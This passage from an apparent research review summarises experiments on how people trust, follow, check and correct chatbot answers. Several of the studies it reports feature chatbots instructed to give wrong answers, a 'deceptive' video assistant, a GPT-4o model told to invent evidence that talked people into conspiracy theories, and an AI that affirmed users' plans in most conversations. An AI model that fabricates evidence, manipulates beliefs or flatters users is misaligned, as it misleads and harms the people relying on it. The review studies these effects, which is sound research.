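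Participants rated the credibility of the advice from 1 to 5, giving the human nurse's advice an average of 3.53, ChatGPT's 3.21 and the AI nurse's 3.13. The difference between the two AI sources was not statistically significant, so describing a chatbot as a medical specialist didn't make its advice more credible. Whether the advice seemed intuitive mattered about as much as who gave it. Intuitive advice averaged 3.46 and counterintuitive advice 3.12. The difference was 0.20 for the question about diet and 0.48 for the one about chest pain.

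The effect of intuition may make plausible errors hard to correct. If a chatbot's wrong answer sounds right, an accurate correction will probably sound wrong, and the chest pain result suggests that people will penalize it most when the stakes are high. This is an extrapolation, because Landrum and colleagues tested accurate advice rather than corrections. Landrum also told Dolan (2026), in *People trust human nurses more than AI*, that the experiment didn't measure whether people can tell when AI medical advice is wrong, and that someone in a real health scare might react differently.

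In the sunscreen experiment with 1,059 participants, Greussing and colleagues also attributed the same text to either a chatbot, ChatAI, or a scientist, "Prof. Dr. J. Schmidt". Based on the machine heuristic, they predicted that people would find the chatbot more objective and therefore trust it more. People instead trusted the scientist more (5.64 out of 7, compared with 5.11 for the chatbot) and considered the scientist more objective. Landrum and colleagues tested the same heuristic by predicting that people would see less political bias in the AI sources' advice than in the nurse's, but they found no such difference.

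The two experiments don't rule this out, because both compared the machine with a qualified professional. People might still prefer a machine to a human who has no credentials or whom they suspect of having an agenda. Some people also distrust professionals. Landrum and colleagues asked participants whether they agreed with statements such as that they understood their own health better than most doctors. Those who agreed more strongly rated the AI nurse as more competent (a correlation of 0.18) and the human nurse as less benevolent (−0.13), but didn't rate ChatGPT as more competent. These correlations are weak and the researchers hadn't predicted them, but they matter because a patient who sees medical professionals this way is probably more likely than others to reject a nurse's correction, and might accept the same correction from a specialized AI.

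A more recent experiment, reported in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), seems to contradict these findings. Participants used a live text chat to discuss a decision about giving to charity with an adviser, either ChatGPT-5.5 or another participant, and the researchers told them truthfully which it was. They rated the AI as much more trustworthy than the human adviser, and its advice as more convincing and of higher quality. The table compares this result with the two earlier ones, giving each gap in trust in standard deviations because the studies used different scales. For the nurse, the measure is benevolence, which included a question about trustworthiness.

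| Experiment | Human adviser | Wording | More trusted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landrum and colleagues | Nurse | Same for human and ChatGPT | Human | 0.46 |
| Greussing and colleagues | Scientist | Same for human and AI | Human | 0.50 |
| Maier and colleagues | Another participant | Each wrote their own | AI | 0.92 |

The experiments differ in at least two ways that could explain the reversal. The human advisers in the charity experiment were randomly chosen participants rather than experts. The AI also wrote far more than they did, averaging 525 words per conversation compared with 64.5, and it shared more facts and more often gave reasons for its recommendations. If people judge advice mainly by its content, they could prefer a nurse to ChatGPT when both give the same two paragraphs, but prefer ChatGPT to a stranger who types a few short lines.

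The AI was also more agreeable, affirming the participant's plans in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. Participants noticed the difference but didn't seem to hold it against the AI, since they tended to rate advisers who agreed with them as less manipulative. This matters for corrections because a librarian who tells a patron that a book doesn't exist has to disagree with them, and the patron may have come from a long, friendly conversation with a chatbot that took their side.

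Only 64% of the people who chatted with a human believed that they had, but the results were much the same when Maier and colleagues looked only at people who believed it.

### When an AI says that someone is lying

*Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people defer more to an AI when it is accurate and its verdicts are confident. Each of the 373 participants read ten first-person accounts of events such as an operation, a car accident or a missed deadline at work, half of which were lies. Each account came with a verdict from a fictitious lie-detecting AI, shown on a slider from −50 (certainly a lie) to +50 (certainly true). Participants then set a slider of their own. The researchers told some participants that the AI was right 54% of the time and others that it was right 89% of the time.

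People followed the more accurate AI more closely, but they resisted its accusations of lying. When the AI called an account a lie, participants' own ratings were an average of 19 points closer to the truthful end of the slider than the AI's. When it called an account true, their ratings were only 5 points closer to the false end. The more confident the accusation, the further their ratings were from it.

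Loconte and colleagues interpret this last result as a rejection of confident accusations, but arithmetic may explain some of it. Suppose a participant tends to believe people, would rate every account at +20 without help, and always settles on the midpoint between +20 and the AI's verdict.

| AI's verdict | Participant's answer | Distance from the AI |
|---|---|---|
| −5 (hesitant accusation) | +7.5 | 12.5 |
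| −45 (confident accusation) | −12.5 | 32.5 |
| +5 (hesitantly true) | +12.5 | 7.5 |
| +45 (confidently true) | +32.5 | 12.5 |

The imaginary participant's final judgment is furthest from the AI's verdict when the AI confidently calls the account a lie, but that is also the only verdict that persuades them the account is a lie. A person can therefore deviate more from a confident AI while being influenced more by it. The participant also reproduces the contrast between accusations and verdicts of "true", because they already lean towards believing the account. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people start out believing each other than that an AI's confidence puts them off.

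It is fairly good evidence of underreliance, however. Given one true account and one lie, the more accurate AI would score the true one higher 90% of the time. Participants who had seen its verdicts did so only 76% of the time, so they would have done better to copy it. Overconfidence was part of the reason they didn't. Even participants who had the 89% accurate AI rated their own performance slightly above the AI's, although people generally detect lies no better than chance. Reluctance to accuse someone of lying may also have contributed.

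An accusation of lying resembles a correction, since both declare that somebody's statement is false. If people start by assuming that statements are true, then a chatbot's false claim benefits from that assumption and a second chatbot's correction has to overcome it, however accurate the second chatbot is. The comparison isn't perfect, because saying that a novel doesn't exist accuses nobody of dishonesty. (A patron who thinks the librarian is hiding the book might feel otherwise.)

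### From ratings to belief and action

Most of these experiments measured how credible an answer or its source seemed, which may not predict whether people act on the answer. In the nurse experiment, Landrum and colleagues partly addressed this by also asking whether the fictional patient should follow the advice. The adviser's identity mattered less for this question than for credibility, and the intuitiveness of the advice mattered more. Identity accounted for roughly 3% of the variation in credibility but only 1% of the variation in whether participants thought the patient should follow the advice, while intuitiveness accounted for 3% and 5%. Participants may still act differently when the decision is their own.

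In the charity experiment, Maier and colleagues entered participants in a real lottery for £97 and asked how much they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. People with an AI adviser chose to give an average of £25.80, compared with £28.30 for people with a human adviser and £30.40 for people with no adviser. None of the differences was statistically significant, so an advantage of 0.92 standard deviations in trust produced no detectable difference in donations. The amounts people had favoured before the conversation strongly predicted their final decisions.

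Differences in trust may not have affected decisions because the AI and human advisers recommended similar amounts. When they suggested an amount, the AI's suggestions averaged £36.70 and the humans' £35.90. This similarity seems to have come from the conversations, because when the researchers asked the same model directly how to divide the money, it gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times. In conversation it accommodated the participants, which removed most of its opportunity to influence them. A factual dispute leaves less room for this kind of accommodation, at least if the chatbot sticks to its answer.

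The evidence on belief is strongest for explanations, because the MIT Media Lab researchers measured how far people changed their minds about specific headlines. For fluency and a conversational style, the evidence is mainly ratings, and people who enjoy a well-written answer may rate it highly without relying on it. Liao and Sundar did find, however, that both ratings of a false answer and acceptance of its claim fall among people who check it. A specialist label had no effect for the AI nurse, and a general warning had little or no effect in the two experiments that tested one. A company that wanted its users to doubt wrong answers would therefore probably achieve more by having the chatbot say which of its claims are uncertain, or by making checks hard to skip, than by changing the notice at the bottom of the screen.

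## Experiments in which people followed or checked a wrong AI answer

In these experiments, an AI gives people wrong answers during a task and nobody corrects it. Participants can ignore the AI, and in some of the experiments they can also say they don't know or look for the answer elsewhere. The results show whether people look for a correction, but not how they would respond to one. Many participants never looked, and some of those who did probably found sources that repeated the error.

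### Giving up "I don't know"

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people in total. Everyone got the same six film questions, such as which animal is on the bow of the pirate ship in *Asterix and Obelix*, and could decline to answer. Some participants had no AI. Others could ask one or, in the last experiment, saw its answer without asking.

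The researchers chose visual details that online text rarely mentions, so that the AI, Step 3.5 Flash, would make something up. Its answers for the ship were a boar, a crocodile or a wolf, but the ship actually has a sea monster or a griffin. Participants in the first experiment queried the model live, and those in the later ones saw one of three answers it had given earlier. In Studies 2 to 4, half of the participants earned 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. The table gives average percentages of the six questions.

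| Study | Paid for accuracy | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI | Correct without AI | Correct with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

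The share of people without an AI who said "I don't know" varied a lot between versions. It was lowest in Study 2, perhaps because that study also asked people how confident they were after each question, which may have encouraged them to guess. But in every version, access to the AI nearly eliminated "I don't know" answers.

In Study 2, unpaid participants without an AI rated their confidence at 30 out of 100 on average, close to the 28% of questions they got right. Those with an AI rated it at 76 but got 10% right. People who are fairly sure of a wrong answer have much less reason to ask a librarian or search a catalogue than people who know they don't know the answer.

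Participants who had the AI answered more questions but gave fewer correct answers in total, so it must have displaced some correct answers as well as supplying answers to questions people would have skipped. One of the 18 prepared answers (a green turtle) counted as correct, so someone who copied the AI every time would have scored about 6%, or a little more if they shortened some answers. Unpaid participants in Study 4, who saw the AI's answer to every question, scored 7%.

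Reliance on AI is usually hard to study because following good advice is sensible. If an AI is right 95% of the time, someone who stops saying "I don't know" and copies its answers saves effort with little risk of error. Marcoccia and colleagues avoided this problem by making the AI's advice almost useless, so participants who stopped saying "I don't know" did not become more accurate.

This rules out the explanation that participants were sensibly relying on an AI that was reliable on these questions, but it doesn't show that they were unreasonable to expect a reliable one. They didn't know which model they were using or that the researchers had picked questions it would get wrong. When the researchers tried GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest question, about a car in an Italian comedy, but they were often right about the others. Someone used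 to those models would have had some reason to trust an AI about a film. The experiments are better evidence of the harm misplaced trust does than of how often it occurs.

### Wrong answers people might have given anyway

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) used errors that people make on their own, unlike the wrong answer about a pirate ship, which few people would have come up with. Its three experiments, with 1,372 people, used seven puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with a wrong answer that comes to mind easily. In the best-known puzzle from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

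Some participants could consult a chatbot built on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation. In the first experiment, a laboratory study of 359 people, those who had the chatbot consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its advice 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% of the time if it was wrong.

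Wrong advice changed people's answers less than 79.8% of the time. That figure covers only the puzzles on which they consulted the chatbot. Across all the puzzles for which the chatbot had a wrong answer ready, people asked for that answer and then gave it about 42% of the time. Many of them would have given the same answer without asking, since participants without a chatbot got 54% of the puzzles wrong.

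Comparing accuracy gives a better estimate of the harm. People without a chatbot got 45.8% of the puzzles right, while those with one got 71.0% right when it was accurate and 31.5% when it was wrong. Wrong advice therefore lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points overall. If it affected only people who consulted the chatbot, it lowered their accuracy by about 27 points, which is a large effect but much smaller than one would infer from the 80% figure.

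Shaw and Nave call this pattern "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. Their data show whether a participant's answer matched the chatbot's, but scrutiny is harder to observe. Someone who thought "10 cents", read the chatbot's explanation and found it convincing would count as having surrendered, as would someone who copied the answer without reading the puzzle. The confidence ratings fit their interpretation somewhat better. People with the chatbot were more confident overall (77%, compared with 65% without it), even though about half of its answers were wrong, and their confidence didn't fall significantly as the number of wrong answers rose.

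### What money and feedback changed

The payment rule that Marcoccia and colleagues used added 10 cents for a right answer and deducted 10 cents for a wrong one, so a guess made money on average only if it had a better than even chance of being right. In Study 2, paid participants who had no AI lost about 1.2 cents per question. Those with an AI lost about 6.4 cents, because they got 81% of the questions wrong and almost never answered "I don't know." Both groups would have done better, on average, by answering "I don't know" every time.

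Payment made people somewhat more careful. In Study 2, they consulted the AI on an average of 4.93 of the six questions when they were paid for accuracy, compared with 5.44 when they weren't. In Study 3, which reminded them of the payment rule before every question, the figures were 4.53 and 5.27. Payment also raised the accuracy of people with an AI by about 5 to 7 points in each study. But most of the AI's effect on how often people answered "I don't know" remained. The researchers had predicted that payment would make people decline to answer less often when an AI was available, but they found no evidence of this.

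Some of the paid participants may have looked up the answers, but the researchers didn't record whether they did. If many had, payment should also have improved the accuracy of people without an AI, and in Studies 3 and 4 it didn't. Payment seems more likely to have made people trust the AI less and their own memories more.

Shaw and Nave found a larger effect in their third experiment, which combined payment with feedback. Half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the other half. They also followed right advice slightly more often, 92.2% of the time compared with 87.6%, so they were better at telling right advice from wrong, not just less trusting of the chatbot.

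| Chatbot | Correct with no payment or feedback | Correct with payment and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |

Participants did better with payment and feedback, but a wrong chatbot still lowered their accuracy. Accuracy was 12 points lower with a wrong chatbot than with none in the group that got neither payment nor feedback, and 19 points lower in the group that got both. The difference between those gaps could be due to chance, since each participant attempted only one puzzle without the chatbot, but the results show no sign that payment and feedback made the gap smaller.

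Feedback is the closest thing to a correction in these two sets of experiments. It came too late to change the answer it referred to, but it could teach people that the chatbot made mistakes. That might explain why the change was larger with payment and feedback than with payment alone, but so might the difference in tasks. Someone who doubts the chatbot's price for the ball can do the sum again, but someone who has forgotten what was on the pirate ship can't work out the answer. Shaw and Nave always gave payment and feedback together, so their experiment can't show how much each contributed.

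In the second experiment, a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle reduced accuracy, but people followed wrong advice about as often with the limit (72%) as without it (75%).

### Who checks

Yazan and colleagues let participants check a chatbot's answers against other sources, as people can in everyday life. The 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions of fact, each with the chatbot's answer already on the page. The chatbot was right on three and wrong on three. Participants could press a button to open a web search or use any other source, and a browser extension logged the pages they visited. The researchers had planned to reuse questions that earlier chatbots got wrong, but newer chatbots could answer most of those, so they wrote five of the six themselves.

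According to the logs, 82 people visited a source other than an AI for all six questions, 54 did so for some, and 63 did so for none. Trust in chatbots was the strongest measured predictor of whether someone checked, and people who trusted them more checked less. People also visited non-AI sources more when they thought a question was too hard for the chatbot.

Whether the chatbot's answer was right or wrong had no detectable effect on how often participants checked it. This is probably the most important result for the study of corrections, because it suggests that users can't rely on noticing which answers need correcting. When the researchers asked how they decided whether to trust the chatbot, 115 participants said they checked under certain conditions, often when an answer sounded wrong. If that intuition had worked well, participants should have checked wrong answers more often than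 right ones. Another participant wrote, "I use chatgpt through my day, so I kind of blindly trust it".

People who judged a question too hard for the chatbot were more likely to reject its answer, which helped them when it was wrong and hurt them when it was right. Across all the questions, this judgment was associated with slightly lower accuracy. People who felt more familiar with a question did worse when the chatbot was wrong. Those who knew AI terms such as "hallucination" and "token" did better when it was wrong, although they didn't check its answers significantly more often. They may have been better at judging what they found.

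In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, 170 of the 485 participants used the chatbot once or not at all, and their accuracy barely depended on whether its answer would have been right. Across the three experiments, people who trusted AI more were more vulnerable to its errors, and people who did better on a short reasoning test or said they enjoyed thinking hard were less vulnerable. These are correlations, so they don't show that teaching someone to distrust AI would make them reason better.

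Whether people checked an answer depended more on the user than on the chatbot's style. Yazan and colleagues gave half of their participants a warm version of the chatbot, which opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. Its users had 2.1 times the odds of agreeing with a wrong answer as users of the neutral version, but they were no less likely to check. The researchers emphasize that the effect was statistically significant only for wrong answers, but the estimate for right answers was almost as large (1.9 times the odds) and narrowly missed significance. Warmth may therefore make people more likely to agree whether or not the answer is right. Warmth had no significant effect on how many questions people got right.

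### When checking doesn't help

People who visited more AI sources, such as other chatbots and AI search summaries, were more accurate, but people who visited more ordinary web pages were not. Yazan and colleagues suggest that checking answers with another AI could therefore be a good strategy.

The web search results depend a lot on the questions. The researchers wrote questions on topics where sources conflict, and used the most common misleading search result as the chatbot's wrong answer. For example, the chatbot sometimes said that Venezuela has the second-highest plant biodiversity in South America, when the right answer was Colombia. Wikipedia's article on megadiverse countries also ranked Venezuela above Colombia. A participant who searched could easily find a page that agreed with the chatbot and stop there. The researchers think many did, because they saw the chatbot's answer first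 and treated one matching source as confirmation.

This is the problem of dependent sources from the worked example above. The same confusion can cause both the chatbot's error and the web page's. Searching should work better when the chatbot has invented a novel, because there is usually no misleading page to find.

The study also gives only limited support for asking another AI. People who used AI sources more than others tended to get more questions right, but each person did no better on the questions where they used those sources most. We would expect this pattern if, for example, people who are good at research also like to consult several AIs, even if the extra AIs don't help.

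People who used other AI sources were clearly more accurate only when the original chatbot was right. When it was wrong, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. A second AI may therefore have mainly reassured people who already had a correct answer. The researchers logged which pages people visited but not what the pages said, so it is unknown how often a second AI contradicted the first.

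The sample may also be unusual. Most people who started the survey left after learning they had to install a browser extension, and it's hard to say whether those who stayed check answers more or less than the average user. Anyone who wanted privacy could have searched in a different browser.

### With the evidence on the same screen

In another experiment, videos containing the correct answers stayed on participants' screens throughout. For *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, Møller, Bassignana and colleagues (2026) asked 917 people questions about the Louvre robbery of 2025, the Olympic Games and the loss of the Titan submersible. Participants completed 8,253 tasks in total over three rounds, using videos that lasted either under a minute or between one and five minutes. Two-thirds of the conditions also included an AI assistant with access to the videos. In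 one version, the assistant was helpful for two rounds and then, without warning, gave plausible wrong answers in the third.

In the round with wrong answers, people skipped the relevant part of the video for 45% of the questions about short videos and 60% of those about long ones. When they skipped it, they got about 20% of the questions right, around 30 points below people who also skipped it but had no assistant. When they watched it, they were 5 to 9 points less accurate than people who watched it without an assistant. Average confidence was about 4.5 out of 5 whether people had a helpful assistant, a deceptive one or none.

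Watching probably protected people, but the experiment can't show exactly how much, because participants chose what to watch and those who watched may have been more careful in other ways.

Skipping the videos was also a reasonable habit. While the assistant was helpful, people who skipped the relevant part were only 5 to 8 points less accurate than those who watched it, and using the assistant saved time. Over the three rounds, the share of questions for which people relied on the assistant alone rose by 15 points for short videos and 17 for long ones. Møller and colleagues caution that their results reflect trust built by helpful answers, so people might respond differently to an assistant that was wrong from the start.

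A few people did become suspicious. With short videos, participants asked the assistant and then checked the video on 7.9% of questions when the assistant was helpful and 15.7% when it was deceptive. With long videos, the figures were 9.9% and 13.8%. Some of this increase might have happened anyway, since the figures for the helpful assistant include earlier rounds, when people used it less. People also slowed down. In the third round with short videos, those with an assistant had been about 15% faster than those without one, but they lost this advantage when the assistant gave wrong answers.

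This differs from the web search experiment, in which the researchers detected no extra checking in response to wrong answers. One possible reason is that a single check against a video could show whether the assistant was wrong. A participant who caught one clear error had a reason to check the next answer, whereas someone comparing conflicting web pages might never be sure that the chatbot had made an error. Even so, most people who asked the deceptive assistant didn't then check its answer against a video, although the video was only a few centimetres away.

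### When the AI's mistake is a fact-check

*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2024) tested AI fact-checks in an experiment with 2,159 Americans, who saw 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some participants said whether they believed each headline, and others said whether they would share it. ChatGPT 3.5, which is far behind current models, wrote the fact-checks in March 2023. It correctly called 18 of the 20 false headlines false. Of the 20 true ones, it called three true, was unsure about 13 and called four false.

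Participants who saw those four mistaken fact-checks were 12.75 points less likely to believe the headlines than people who saw no fact-checks. They were also about 9 points more likely to believe false headlines when ChatGPT was unsure about them. Overall, ChatGPT's fact-checks didn't significantly change discernment, the share of true headlines people believe minus the share of false ones they believe.

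Fact-checks written by people improved discernment by 18 points. But the human checks gave clear verdicts on true headlines, which ChatGPT mostly didn't, and DeVerna and colleagues collected the data on human checks about a year later. The result therefore doesn't show that participants preferred human fact-checkers. It is safer to conclude that an AI's mistaken "false" verdict can make people doubt something true, even though most of its other "false" verdicts are right.

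In one version of the experiment, participants chose whether to open each of ChatGPT's 40 fact-checks. About half opened nearly all of them (36.7 on average), and the rest opened 7.5 on average. Participants in the web search experiment split in a similar way. In both experiments, and in Liao and Sundar's test of an optional verification button, a large share of people left an easy check unused, but the three experiments differ too much to yield a general rate of checking.

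When ChatGPT correctly called a headline false, people who had chosen to read the fact-check were 29 points more likely to believe the headline than people who hadn't. The fact-check probably didn't cause this, since participants who had to read every fact-check showed no such increase. More likely, people opened fact-checks on headlines they already believed, hoping for confirmation, and kept their belief when they didn't get it.

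## Experiments that correct false claims made by an AI

In a few experiments, an AI told people something false and they then received a correction. Belief in the false claim fell wherever researchers measured it afterwards, sometimes below its starting level. But the participants had better reasons to accept the correction than most chatbot users do, and none of them had to choose between a human critic and a chatbot that stood by its answer.

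### Talking people into a conspiracy theory and out again

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence that it was true from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people who answered between 25 and 75. A chatbot then argued either for or against the theory, and in three of the experiments its instructions allowed it to invent evidence.

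The people who had heard the case for the theory then got a two-part correction. First, they read that the AI might have used false or fabricated information and confirmed that they understood this. Next, they talked with a new copy of GPT-4o, which had the transcript of the first conversation and the instructions given to the first AI. Its task was to rebut each false claim.

In Study 1 (1,092 people), the first chatbot was a version of GPT-4o with almost no safeguards. Study 2 (814 people) used the standard version, which misled people just as readily. The table shows average changes in belief, in points out of 100.

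| | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| After the AI argued for the theory | +13.6 | +11.9 |
| During the correction that followed | −19.2 | −15.4 |
| Final belief compared with the start | −5.8 | −3.2 |
| After the AI argued against the theory (other group) | −12.1 | −12.9 |

(The first three rows don't add up exactly, because the researchers adjusted some figures for people's starting beliefs.)

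One participant in Study 2 suspected that the government was spreading "chemtrails" to control people's behaviour, and rated this theory at 49. GPT-4o agreed and made up evidence. By the end of the conversation, the participant wrote that "we need to stand up to people in power" and rated the theory at 99. The second GPT-4o explained that the trails are contrails, and the rating fell to 10. Few people moved this far. In Study 1, 7% moved 40 points or more towards a theory.

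Before the correction, people if anything preferred the AI that misled them. In Study 1, they scored it 6.15 out of 10 for telling them things they hadn't heard before, compared with 5.14 for the AI that argued against the theory, and they rated its arguments stronger. They also found it less adversarial, perhaps because it agreed with something they already half believed. Trust in AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale among people who talked to the misleading AI, and by 0.37 among the others. The researchers didn't ask about trust again after the correction, so the experiments can't show whether people trusted AI less after learning it had deceived them.

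The correction more than cancelled the average effect of the misleading conversation, but it may not have removed all of that conversation's influence. In Study 1, people who heard only the case against the theory ended 12.1 points below their starting belief, while people who were misled and then corrected ended 5.8 points below. The gap was wider in Study 2. This could be the continued influence effect, or it could reflect the different aims of the two conversations. The AI arguing against the theory could use any argument, while the correcting AI had to address the errors in the misleading conversation.

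An automated fact-check rated only 26.5% of the first AI's claims in Study 1 as false. Many of the others were true facts that the AI had selected or arranged to suggest a false conclusion. In Study 3, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate claims, and it still raised belief by 4.6 points. A corrector who looks only for false statements would not rebut this kind of argument.

### Why that correction was easy to accept

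The experimenters told people that the AI might have deceived them, which settled most of the dispute before the second conversation began. A library patron gets no such notice from a neutral party. The corrector was also an AI, so people who trusted AI enough to be misled had some reason to trust the correction too. Across the four experiments, people who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more in whichever direction it argued. The correcting AI had access to exactly what the first AI had said, whereas a librarian may see only a title on a piece of paper. Participants had also held their new belief for just a few minutes.

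For ethical reasons, Costello and colleagues corrected everyone they had misled. Without an uncorrected group, the study can't show how much of the 19.2-point fall would have happened anyway as people became less convinced of the theory after the conversation. It also can't separate the effect of the written notice from that of the conversation.

Study 4 also helps show whether people responded to the content of the correction or just discarded everything the first AI had told them. This time, people whom the AI had argued *out* of a theory also talked to the corrector. Their belief stayed low, while the belief of the people it had misled fell again. If both groups had simply discarded the first conversation, both should have moved back towards their starting point. GPT-4o did all the correcting, although the models it corrected, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, were much newer.

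Participants in Study 4 also wrote mock social media posts about their theory. Talking to an AI that argued against the theory cut the share of people willing to post in its favour by about 24 percentage points. Among people who talked to one of the three models that argued for the theories, that share rose by only 4 to 9 points, and none of the increases was statistically significant. A fourth model, GPT-5.2, mostly refused to argue for them. So an AI can convince people of a false claim without making them willing to defend it in public. People who defend such a claim, to a librarian or online, may be a small and unusual part of those who believe it.

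### A fact-check of an article by ChatGPT

*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 620 Americans that includes the comparison missing from the conspiracy experiments. Most participants read an article in favour of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich eventually benefit everyone. ChatGPT had written the article's seven main arguments on request, including fake experts and statistics. The byline named either ChatGPT or a person, "Alex Kennedy". A control group read only a few neutral sentences about economics.

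Some of those who saw ChatGPT's byline then read a 77-word note that fact-checkers had found some of the arguments misleading and the evidence largely incorrect. The note also summarized the usual criticisms of the theory. Others read a warning before the article that AI systems can be biased and invent evidence. A third group got both. Everyone then rated their agreement with seven statements, such as that cutting taxes for corporations and high earners would benefit all of society.

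The note reduced agreement by 0.36 standard deviations compared with the article alone, but people who read the note still agreed more than the control group did. The reported test statistics imply that the note removed about 43% of the article's effect. The advance warning removed about 30%, which was not statistically significant, and the two together removed about 76%. It is safer to say that the remaining effect was too small for Spearing and colleagues to detect than to say, as they do, that the combination eliminated the article's influence.

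The note removed 43% of the effect, while the correcting AI in the conspiracy experiments removed more than all of it. The format may partly explain the gap, since the note was short and the correcting AI answered the arguments one by one. The statements were also opinions about policy, so someone could accept that ChatGPT invented a professor and still favor tax cuts.

The article was about as persuasive when attributed to ChatGPT as when attributed to Alex Kennedy. The advance warning lowered people's trust in AI-generated information but did not significantly change their agreement with the article. The fact-check lowered their agreement but had no significant effect on their trust, so learning about one error may not make users more cautious about the next.

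This experiment comes closest to a fact-checker correcting a chatbot, but participants read an article instead of asking their own questions, the fact-checkers were anonymous, and ChatGPT could not reply.

### When the chatbot corrects itself

Sen and Lee directly compared self-correction with external correction, using Drew, the friendly chatbot that made a false claim about spinach or sleep. Drew and the participant first made small talk on topics such as favourite dishes. Drew then made the false claim while they discussed health, and they chatted some more before the correction. When a chatbot delivered the correction, it asked for the participant's reasons, challenged those reasons with evidence and invited the participant to reflect.

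As described earlier, belief in the false claim fell by similar amounts whether the correction came from Drew itself, the "expert" chatbot Dr. Kerry or a web page, but people trusted Drew more when it had corrected itself. They also rated its expertise higher then (5.52 out of 7, compared with 4.72 and 4.78).

Sen and Lee conclude that the three corrections reduced belief equally well, but their study was too small to show that. They recruited 120 people, but their statistics imply that they analysed about 102, with roughly 33 in each of the two chatbot groups and 36 in the web page group. Their description of the participants doesn't explain why the numbers differ. With groups this small and answers this varied, the true difference between Drew's correction and Dr. Kerry's could plausibly be anything from 1.1 points in Dr. Kerry's favour to 0.7 points in Drew's. The average fall in belief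 was about 2.8 points, so Dr. Kerry's correction could have been more than a third more effective without the study detecting it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 points, researchers would need about 280 people in each group.

The difference in trust is better supported, though just as imprecise. Sen and Lee estimate that the true advantage of self-correction over each alternative is between about 0.2 and 1.4 points. They describe self-correction as preserving trust, but they had no ratings from before the mistake and no group in which Drew's error went uncorrected. Self-correction may have prevented a loss of trust or made Drew seem better than it had before the mistake. People in the self-correction group had also just watched Drew gather evidence and reason with them, so part of the advantage could come from that rather than from Drew admitting the error.

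Participants' comments suggest that admitting the mistake did matter. One said that Drew's willingness to check its own statements "makes him appear more honest". The same small talk could seem warm or manipulative, depending on who revealed the mistake. In the group where Dr. Kerry revealed it and Drew admitted nothing, one participant decided that Drew had been "super friendly to cover up the fact that they wanted to lie".

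Sen and Lee also found that people who had told Drew more about themselves changed their minds more, but only when Drew did the correcting (a correlation of 0.38, compared with about zero in the other groups). If this holds up, people who are attached to a chatbot would be especially responsive to its own corrections but no more responsive than anyone else to a doctor's. The result is tentative because the researchers tried many combinations of eight measures on about 33 people. They also report that four measures of the relationship explained 82.5% of the variation in belief change in this group, but their statistics suggest that they used a form of regression that inflates this figure. The usual calculation would give roughly 30%.

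Drew volunteered its correction after a single mistake, but Sen and Lee review research on robots in which apologies, explanations and promises didn't fully restore trust after repeated errors. The wording of an apology may also matter. In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab (2025) asked 162 people to compare chatbots' apologies for factual errors, fabrications and bias. They generally preferred apologies that explained the mistake to ones that were merely polite or sympathetic. This doesn't show whether people believe the chatbot afterwards.

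### What an error costs the chatbot

In a much larger experiment, *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) measured trust before and after people learned that a chatbot was wrong. They showed 5,151 people a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, physics or medicine. Some saw a wrong answer, such as advice to water a snake plant every day and keep it in direct sunlight, or a starting dose of a blood pressure drug five times too high. Before learning the truth, people rated the wrong answers almost as accurate as the right ones (3.63 out of 5, compared with 3.78).

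The researchers then revealed the correct answer and told participants whether the chatbot had been right. In the conditions where the chatbot signalled either high or low confidence, trust fell by 1.42 points on a five-point scale when the answer was wrong and rose by 0.45 when it was right. The fall was therefore about three times as large as the rise. This may be reasonable, because people who already expect a right answer learn little from getting one. Trust also fell slightly more when the chatbot had signalled high confidence than when it had signalled low confidence.

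Differences between the studies may explain why this result does not match that of the fact-check of ChatGPT's article, which had no significant effect on trust. Spearing and colleagues asked about AI-generated information in general, while Warren and colleagues asked about the particular chatbot that had just made the mistake and reminded people of the mistake in the question itself. Participants also knew nothing about that chatbot except the mistake.

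Real users have usually seen more of a chatbot's answers than participants in an experiment have. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants saw the right answers after each conversation. They rated the reliability of a chatbot that was always wrong at 2.5 out of 7. They rated one with a mixed record at 3.9, close to the 4.1 for one that was always right. Someone who has had hundreds of useful answers from a chatbot may accept a librarian's correction and still, reasonably, trust the chatbot almost as much as before. Warren and colleagues didn't ask whether people still believed the wrong answer after the reveal, so their experiment can't show how often people resist even an authoritative correction.

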